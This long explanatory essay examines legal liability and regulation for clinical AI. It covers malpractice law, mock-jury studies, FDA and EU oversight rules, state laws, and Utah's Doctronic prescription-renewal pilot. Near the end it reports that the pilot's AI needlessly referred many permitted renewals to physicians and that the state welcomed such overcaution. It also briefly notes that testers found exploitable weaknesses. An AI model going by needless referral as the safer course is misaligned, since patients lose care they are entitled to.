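A medical board can take disciplinary action against a physician's license before anyone is hurt, for instance if the physician approves AI-drafted orders without reading them. US boards are only starting to work out how to handle AI. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group in October 2026 to begin developing recommendations for them.

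Legal liability concerns who must compensate the patient. It usually requires an injury, so a physician who approves orders without reading them owes no damages if all the orders happen to be right.

### What the patient has to prove

To win a malpractice claim against the anesthesiologist, the woman has to establish four things:

1. Duty: the anesthesiologist was responsible for her care.
2. Breach: the care fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done.
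3. Causation: the breach led to her injury.
4. Damage: she suffered a loss, such as kidney failure.

AI mostly complicates the second and third. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that US and German courts once tied the standard of care closely to what physicians customarily do. Both now lean toward what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available. US juries often have to choose between experts hired by the two sides, while German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

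Under either approach, the AI's answer is evidence but does not set the standard of care. If the software was right and the anesthesiologist disagreed, that alone does not prove negligence, which depends on whether the disagreement was reasonable at the time.

Causation can be harder to prove than breach. A patient generally has to show that better care would probably have prevented the injury. If an anesthesiologist ignored an alert and the patient's blood pressure dipped briefly, the defense could cite the PRETREAT trial, in which much better control of blood pressure did not clearly reduce kidney injury. That argument would be weaker if the patient's pressure had stayed very low for half an hour.

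### One recommendation, four outcomes

Suppose instead that the woman's blood pressure falls an hour into the operation. The software attributes the fall to bleeding and recommends a large amount of fluid. The anesthesiologist suspects the woman's weak heart is failing. If so, the fluid could flood her lungs, and she needs a drug to strengthen her heartbeat.

| | Anesthesiologist follows the software | Anesthesiologist rejects it |
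|---|---|---|
| Software is right: she is bleeding | The treatment fits. Little exposure, even if she is injured anyway | The bleeding continues. Exposed, and the log shows a correct warning |
| Software is wrong: her heart is failing | Fluid floods her lungs. Exposed if there were signs of heart failure | The treatment fits. Little exposure, and probably no claim |

An anesthesiologist who wrongly rejected the advice needs to show good reasons, such as a steady blood count and no blood in the surgical field. One who wrongly followed it has a poor defense if the software's recommendation was the only reason. The patient's weak heart was in her record, and a competent anesthesiologist would have considered it before giving her so much fluid.

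Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from a malpractice insurer's perspective, likewise warns that following an AI recommendation does not automatically meet the standard of care. It advises physicians to record why they agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. During an emergency, the anesthesiologist would have to do this afterward, when knowing the outcome may influence their explanation.

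The records also give courts a skewed view of overrides. If an anesthesiologist wrongly rejects a recommendation and the patient is injured, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the log entry, but if the rejection was correct, the patient recovers and nobody sues.

If most anesthesiologists used the software, rejecting its correct advice would be harder to defend, because the patient's lawyer could argue that most colleagues would have followed it. For the same reason, following wrong advice would be easier to defend, unless the patient's condition plainly contradicted it. Anesthesiologists might also have to justify working without the software. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also predicts that the standard of care may come to include AI.

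But common use is a poor test of whether a tool helps patients. If most hospitals bought the Hypotension Prediction Index, an anesthesiologist could be penalized under a standard of care based on custom for relying on an ordinary blood pressure alarm that works about as well. Under a standard based on reasonableness, an expert could at least tell the jury about the trials.

### What mock jurors make of a physician who disagrees with AI

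Courts have decided few such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020 and analyzed answers from 1,356, after excluding others mostly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient.

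Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians at four German academic hospitals.

| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
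|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

In 2020, choosing a dose that matched the AI's advice raised the physician's average rating by 1.22 points, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Physicians who want to avoid liability therefore have a strong reason to accept advice to give standard care, and giving standard care against the AI's advice protects them less than they might expect.

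Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But among US adults in 2023, the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the two samples may have differed in other ways and the fictional hospital used AI routinely in both experiments. Still, it suggests that the 2020 figures are a poor guide to what a jury would think now.

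The participants also heard no expert testimony. In 2020, they rated accepting five times the standard dose as slightly more reasonable than refusing it. An oncologist might have changed their minds by explaining what such a dose can do. The German physicians could judge that for themselves, though they were not necessarily cancer specialists or experienced court experts, yet they rated accepting the nonstandard advice as highly as accepting the standard advice.

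Experiments in radiology show a similar penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people judged two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the figure rose to 72.9 percent when the AI had found it. In the other case, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

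These figures can be used to estimate how strongly the law pushes a physician toward the AI's answer. Suppose the anesthesiologist would lose 72.9 percent of cases after wrongly rejecting the software and 50 percent after wrongly following it, and every injured patient sues. Let q be the probability that the software is wrong. Rejecting it is legally safer only when

(1 − q) × 0.729 < q × 0.50

which requires q to be above about 59 percent. If both mistakes would do the patient equal harm, she is better off with a rejection once q exceeds 50 percent. Between 50 and 59 percent, the anesthesiologist has a legal reason to follow advice that is probably wrong. The gap would be wider if patients were more likely to sue when the log showed an ignored warning.

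When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the brain bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. For an anesthesiologist who had ignored an alarm from the Hypotension Prediction Index, the helpful figure would be how often its alarms are false.

The radiologist's workflow also affected how participants judged liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 participants in which the AI again flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again rejected the finding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the full scenario, in which the patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read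 the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, nearly 75 percent of participants found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had first read it without AI.

Reading the scan twice reduced the blame even though the radiologist reached the same wrong answer and the patient suffered the same injury. Hospitals could therefore adopt the practice for legal protection without knowing whether it makes radiologists more accurate. It also takes time, which may leave less for other patients.

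### Claims in court up to late 2026

Real cases have settled very little about who is responsible. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason the same way, developers will have a financial motive to insist that a physician is in charge, whether or not the physician can realistically catch the software's errors.

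Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are moving the other way and holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Two lawsuits over surgical software may test this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that two patients had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 in which surgeons used TruDi, an Acclarent navigation system that shows them where their instruments are. Acclarent had added AI features to it in 2021. Both patients allege that their strokes resulted from injuries to the carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and one alleges that TruDi misreported the position of the instruments. Acclarent's owner denies that any evidence links the AI to the injuries.

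In September 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over blacked-out parts of documents. The ruling did not find the company at fault, but it matters because patients can rarely prove that software was defective without records of how the company tested it and what it knew.

Other claims involve no physician's decision to review. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, McCullough reports on a suit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 that accuses OpenAI of medical malpractice over ChatGPT's advice to a man who later had a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs. His lawyers may struggle to establish the first element of malpractice, that OpenAI owed him the kind of duty a physician owes a patient.

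### When a hospital or manufacturer may be liable

A hospital is often liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance by installing software without checking that it works on the hospital's patients, or by expecting physicians to approve more drafts than they can read. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared the software, so hospitals were responsible for overseeing it. An individual physician would have had trouble noticing the problem, because the software also gives no alert when a patient is healthy.

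A manufacturer may be liable under either of two rules. Under fault-based liability, the woman must show that the company was careless, for example by never testing the pump's software with an electric scalpel running nearby. Under strict liability, she must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. She does not have to show carelessness, so even a company that tested thoroughly could have to pay.

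Strict liability works well for patients who cannot see how a company developed its software, though proving a defect can still be difficult. A pump that gives one patient too much propofol is not necessarily defective, since every treatment has some risk. US courts have also disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defective products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Cognizant notes that companies building AI into medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive.

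### Blame without control

The American Medical Association objects that physicians can be blamed for harm from AI even when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control, and argues that they should not have to be the safeguard against that harm (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). One of the association's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, that a physician may be unable to verify. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

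The objection is strongest where physicians review drafts in name only. If a physician has too many drafts to check each one against the record, blaming that physician when a draft omits an allergy will not create more time for checking. The objection is weaker for the anesthesiologist with the pump, who can switch to manual control, but only if there is some reason to doubt the reading. A recent dose of ketamine is such a reason, though a hidden software fault may give no warning.

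The argument for holding one person responsible is that it protects patients. If responsibility is divided among a physician, a hospital and two software companies, each can blame the others, and an injured patient may need years and several experts to find out whom to sue. A physician who expects to be held responsible also has a reason to check the AI's advice carefully. Patients in Liège also wanted an identifiable person to take responsibility.

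This is a good argument for having one person who must explain what happened and help the patient seek compensation, but it doesn't show that the same person should pay for everyone's mistakes. The threat of a lawsuit can encourage care, but Bernstein fears it will also lead radiologists to order unnecessary scans to avoid disagreeing with AI. Fear of liability can also keep a machine out of use, and *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* lists it among the reasons so few hospitals adopted Sedasys.

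### Making each party pay for errors it could have prevented

Kallur reports that the association's October guidance assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This is a sensible principle. By that test, the pump's manufacturer should be liable if the software mistakes electrical interference for brain activity, the hospital if it never trained staff to recognize a false reading, and the anesthesiologist for leaving the pump on automatic after giving ketamine.

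The protections the association wants only partly fit this principle. In November 2026, it called for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product. This would give them a reason to choose and test software carefully. But if "as intended" means only that the physician clicked "approve", physicians would have less reason to read the order first. The protection should apply only if the physician made the checks that were possible in the time available.

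NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association's delegates also want to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation. That would counter the penalty seen in the mock-jury experiments. Blanket protection would go too far, because it could cover an anesthesiologist who silenced a correct alarm without looking at the patient. A narrower law could provide that disagreeing with AI is not by itself evidence of negligence and leave the jury to judge the physician's reasons.

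The association also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose performance data. Insurance ensures that an injured patient can collect even when the claim would otherwise bankrupt a small company. But a company that pays the same premium whatever its record has less reason to fix its software, so premiums should rise with the harm its products cause. Insurers would need the performance data to set premiums this way.

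In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses, so a hospital may end up paying for a vendor's mistake. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's liability framework targets these clauses.

Suppose a fault in the pump's software causes $1 million of injuries a year, and the developer could prevent them for $300,000 a year. A developer that pays for all the injuries saves $700,000 by preventing them. If its contracts make hospitals cover 80 percent of the injury costs, the developer pays only $200,000 and saves money by not fixing the fault. The hospitals would be willing to pay for the repair but cannot change the code.

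A fixed three-way split has a similar weakness. The developer's share would be about $333,000, barely enough to justify the repair, and physicians would pay a third of the cost of a fault they could not detect. Reversing the indemnity clause, so that the developer covers hospitals and physicians for faults in its software, would give the developer the full incentive to fix them.

The physicians' association has a stake in who should pay and, like hospitals and device makers, would like others to do more. Bettelheim reports that hospitals want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

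One arrangement would let the injured woman claim from the hospital first and leave the hospital to recover the money from whoever caused the error. She would not have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the anesthesiologist failed. The anesthesiologist would still have to explain the care. Paying first would also give the hospital a reason to buy safer software and refuse bad indemnity clauses, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

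Recovering the money would require a record of what the sensor measured, which version of the software was running, what the screen showed and when the anesthesiologist intervened. If the manufacturer controls that record, it has little reason to keep details that could prove its fault. A purchase contract could require the manufacturer to keep the full record and give the hospital a copy, with the manufacturer presumed responsible if the record is missing.

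## What law and hospital policy let AI do without a physician

Malpractice law applies after an injury, while regulators and hospitals set rules in advance about what software may do and what a clinician must do first. These rules often set conditions, such as that a clinician can see the basis of a recommendation or that somebody can stop the machine, and few simply require a physician to decide.

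### Decision support that needs no FDA review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from that definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance reissued on January 29, explains how the agency reads the exemption. Software must meet all four conditions:

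1. It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

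The Hypotension Prediction Index fails the first condition because a continuous blood pressure recording is a pattern, while a single reading is medical information. A pump guided by brain waves fails it too. Software that estimates the 74-year-old woman's surgical risk from her diagnoses and test results might escape regulation. FDA says it does not intend to regulate a similar program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it does regulate one that predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements.

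Software that gives a single answer is a harder case, because a specific instruction can direct a clinician's judgment. FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance gives examples but no general test for when only one option is appropriate. A developer who counted only the drugs would find one option for the violinist with a possible infection, and would miss that going without the antibiotic was also reasonable.

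The exemption covers only software for professionals. Under the guidance, a program that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, though FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products.

### What independent review means

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient.

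In one of its examples, FDA counts a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and the decision is not urgent. The reason is that the clinician cannot see which information the program used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables mattered most. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs can avoid regulation if it provides full reports of the studies behind the ranking and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case.

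Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. FDA also cites automation bias, which it says gets worse under time pressure. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not settled which decisions are "time critical". The examples give only a rough idea. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape regulation, but not if the prediction is for the next 24 hours.

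FDA's test concerns what a clinician could review, which may be much more than they actually review. A physician who has to approve 40 draft notes an hour has no time to study the basis of each, even if none is urgent. Showing clinicians the basis may not help much either. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted GPT-4's correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests. A good test would include recommendations with a bad basis and measure how often clinicians reject them.

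FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software before hospitals use it. The law relies on the clinician's review instead, so if that review is only a formality, the patient has neither protection.

### Assessing generative AI somewhat as physicians are assessed

LLMs are difficult to test as ordinary devices because users can ask them almost anything and the answers vary. On August 18, 2026, FDA asked for comments on this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a proposed policy. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. It also notes that FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

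The FDA's discussion paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a harm.

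FDA would then assess competence in two stages. Benchmark tests would cover skills such as recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving stable answers when a question is reworded. After that, developers would confirm performance in one or more of these ways:

- running the software on past patients' data;
- running it during real care with its output hidden from clinicians;
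- having actors play patients;
- having clinicians judge its answers to real cases;
- conducting a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial.

The tests would apply to the finished product, because a developer's instructions and safeguards can change how the underlying model behaves. Innolitics reports that the paper draws on a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel disagree about whether physicians should remain in charge, but both think software might need something like a license.

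Whether an AI product passes could depend on which clinicians it is compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possible standards, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Suppose a panel's consensus is right in 95 of 100 cases, the median clinician in 80 and the software in 85. The software would pass if compared with the median clinician but fail if compared with the panel. The median clinician is the fairer standard if the patient would otherwise see an average clinician alone, while the panel is fairer if the software would replace a team of specialists.

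FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which makes money from FDA submissions, has argued for this since 2024, partly because it would cost developers less before they have any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that no one would predict from earlier studies. But a fault would harm some patients before anyone noticed it, so the trade is easier to defend for rash creams than for stroke treatment.

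### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets a general duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment falls into that group. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus agreement delayed the start of the duty for medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

The table applies each clause of Article 14 to the propofol pump.

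| Clause | What it requires | What it could mean for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use | A screen that shows the dose, the BIS and the quality of the signal |
| 2 | Oversight that aims to prevent or reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Protection if someone leaves it on automatic after giving ketamine |
| 3 | Measures that suit the risk, autonomy and setting, built in by the maker, carried out by the user, or both | Dose limits in the software and staffing rules in the hospital |
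| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and detect problems | Knowing which drugs make the BIS unreliable |
| 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Training, and reminders to question a steady reading |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Telling a waking patient from electrical interference |
| 4(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard or reverse its output | Dosing by hand from the start, or changing the rate |
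| 4(e) | Overseers can intervene or halt the system in a safe state | A stop control that does not leave the patient without anesthetic |
| 5 | Two people confirm matches made by certain biometric identification systems | Nothing, since this clause does not concern medical care |

Article 14 does not mention physicians or require anyone to approve each decision. A pump can change the dose every few seconds as long as a suitable person can oversee it. Clause 4 mainly requires the manufacturer to make oversight possible. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

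The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest, because the American College of Physicians reports that training does little to prevent it. The clause on stopping the system is stronger but needs care in anesthesia, because if the pump simply stops, the woman may wake while another drug keeps her from moving. A safe state would have to be something like holding the dose steady at a recently adequate level, with an alarm that calls the anesthesiologist.

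### State laws on review and notice

US states have passed narrower laws, and each applies only to certain uses.

| Law | Trigger | Duty | Exemption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since 2025 | A health insurer uses AI to judge whether care is medically necessary | A physician or other qualified professional must make any decision to deny, delay or change the care | Does not cover a hospital's treatment decisions |
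| California AB 3030, in force since 2025 | A hospital, clinic or practice uses generative AI for a message to a patient about clinical matters | The message must disclose the AI and explain how to reach a person | No notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it. Scheduling and billing messages are also exempt |
| Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including advice on treatment | Review the records the AI creates, and tell patients about its use | Does not cover purely administrative uses |
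| Texas HB 149, in force since 2026 | A provider uses AI in a health care service or treatment | Tell the patient by the day of the service | In an emergency, notice can wait until it is reasonably possible |
| Illinois HB 1806, in force since August 2025 | Someone uses AI in psychotherapy | A licensed professional must approve treatment plans, and AI may not conduct therapy | Excludes peer support, religious counseling and general self-help material |

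California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) would protect the woman only if her insurer's software recommended denying coverage for the operation. It would not affect her anesthetic. Another California law, AB 3030, requires a clinic to disclose its use of AI if a chatbot explains epidurals to her, but does not require it to mention a risk score that only her anesthesiologist sees. In Texas, the clinic should tell her about both the chatbot and the risk score.

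AB 3030 exempts reviewed AI messages from its notice requirement, which gives clinics a reason to have someone review them. The exemption is sensible if the reviewer corrects mistakes, but the law sets no minimum time for a review. A clinic that expects a nurse to approve a message every five seconds could claim the exemption without telling patients that AI wrote the messages. Clinics could keep the notice on reviewed messages and say who checked them.

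Some states also run regulatory sandboxes, programs that let companies test products under relaxed state rules. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among them. A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would allow temporary waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years.

### UpDoc and insulin doses

Under ordinary device law, software can act without a clinician approving each decision. One example is UpDoc, a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician prescribes the app and sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar, meals, missed doses and symptoms by voice, text or a connected meter. The app calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule and tells the patient what to take.

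According to the clearance letter and company summary published by FDA (2025), if a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol covers, the app may change the dose, or lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the protocol doesn't cover the symptom, the app always locks. This is a good design for a system that doesn't diagnose, because it can stop without working out what an unfamiliar symptom means.

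FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin calculator already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable", and the agency relied on usability tests and software documentation. An earlier trial of a voice-based AI for adjusting insulin gives some reason to expect a benefit, but the summary does not cite it.

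FDA also approved six kinds of future changes in advance, including new mealtime dose calculations and a different maximum dose for clinicians to choose from. After every change, the same information must still always produce the same dose.

UpDoc announced in June 2026 that its product was the first cleared medical software with an LLM that talks to patients, according to McGuireWoods. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA's decision summary describes a conversation service but does not mention an LLM. UpDoc's claim and MedTech Dive's report could both be defensible if the LLM only collects information and fixed rules set the dose.

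An app that calculates doses by fixed rules can still record a patient's answers incorrectly. If a patient says her blood sugar is 115 and the app records 150, it can follow its rules correctly and still calculate the wrong dose. The summary gives no figure for how often the conversation service makes such mistakes. Asking the patient to confirm each number on the screen would catch many of them.

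### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed an AI system to go further by suspending some of its rules. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic that the parties could ask to extend, and the program began in January 2026. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the AI may authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents, and the licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, though injured patients can still sue.

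Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The program therefore depends partly on the FDA not intervening.

A renewal works like this:

1. The patient learns that they are dealing with AI, proves their identity, and photographs the pill bottle or old prescription label.
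2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule. If it finds one, a clinician takes over.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies and other medicines.
4. It recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

In Utah's prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's AI may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are eligible for refills, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injections. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

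The agreement does not require access to the patient's ordinary medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether it should. Access matters for drugs that can cause harm without symptoms. A patient on a blood pressure drug may feel well while her potassium rises, and only a laboratory result would reveal it.

The physician's role is supposed to shrink over three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In phase one, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon afterward. In phase three, clinicians check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a check of 10 percent of cases.

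*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. That is a small sample for detecting rare harm. Even if none of 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the state to suspend its AI prescription program. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state had not consulted the board before the launch. Members objected that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, and the chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would change "until we have some deaths". The state refused to stop the program because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, which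 addressed the immediate worry but not the objection to the later phases.

Doctronic's own physicians produced the first five months of results, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. One physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and a second reviewed those the first had disagreed with. For 97 percent of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two agreed. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and neither physician would agree with about 22 of them.

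These 22 were not necessarily dangerous, because the first reviewer typically wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. But the 97 percent agreement rate is biased upward. A second physician examined only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. A fair test would also have had second reviewers examine a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. All the reviewers worked from the information that the AI had collected, which makes it hard to notice a question it failed to ask.

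If the 22 doubtful renewals went out in phase two and physicians checked only 10 percent of cases, they would see about two of the 22. If they reviewed every case afterward, as the state's letter suggests, they could call the pharmacy or the patient about all 22. Utah should settle how many cases physicians will review before phase two begins.

The AI was also often too cautious. It passed 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered the referral unnecessary in 31 percent of those, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. TechTarget also reports Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep, in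 which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after the first careful review. Loosening the rules for renewal would be such a change, and the earlier agreement rates would no longer apply.

About three months into the program, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. After seven months the program was still in phase one, so Utah had tested an AI that advises physicians but not one that renews prescriptions by itself. It would be useful to compare how many patients run out of medicine, and how many suffer side effects, when the AI renews prescriptions and when they are renewed the ordinary way.

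### The hospital's decisions

Even when the law permits a tool, the hospital still has to decide whether to use it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. It asks for a governance structure, privacy and openness toward patients, data security, continuing quality checks, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. For the propofol pump, a hospital could turn this into a sequence:

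1. Choose a tool for a stated problem, such as time spent too deeply anesthetized, and ask the manufacturer which patients its trials left out.
2. Test it on local patients, with its output hidden from the clinicians treating them where that is possible.
3. Decide who may use it and for whom. The hospital might limit the pump to anesthesiologists who have recently shown that they can dose by hand, and exclude patients with an epidural until there is evidence for them.
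4. Record errors, near misses and overrides, and have someone independent examine a sample.
5. Name the people who can switch it off, for one patient and for the whole hospital.

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them locally. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested for bias. The outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model shows what a local test can reveal.

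Local testing is harder for a small hospital. If 2 percent of its patients develop a complication, a hospital testing a warning tool on 1,500 patients would expect about 30 complications. If the tool caught 24 of them, its measured detection rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 61 to 92 percent. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results, provided they use the same version of the software on similar patients.

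In the Kenyan clinics that used AI Consult, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved once managers coached them and tracked their responses, which is some evidence that monitoring changes behavior. But neither study there showed a clear improvement in patients' recovery, so the studies support active management as a way to get clinicians to use a tool, not as a proven way to prevent harm.

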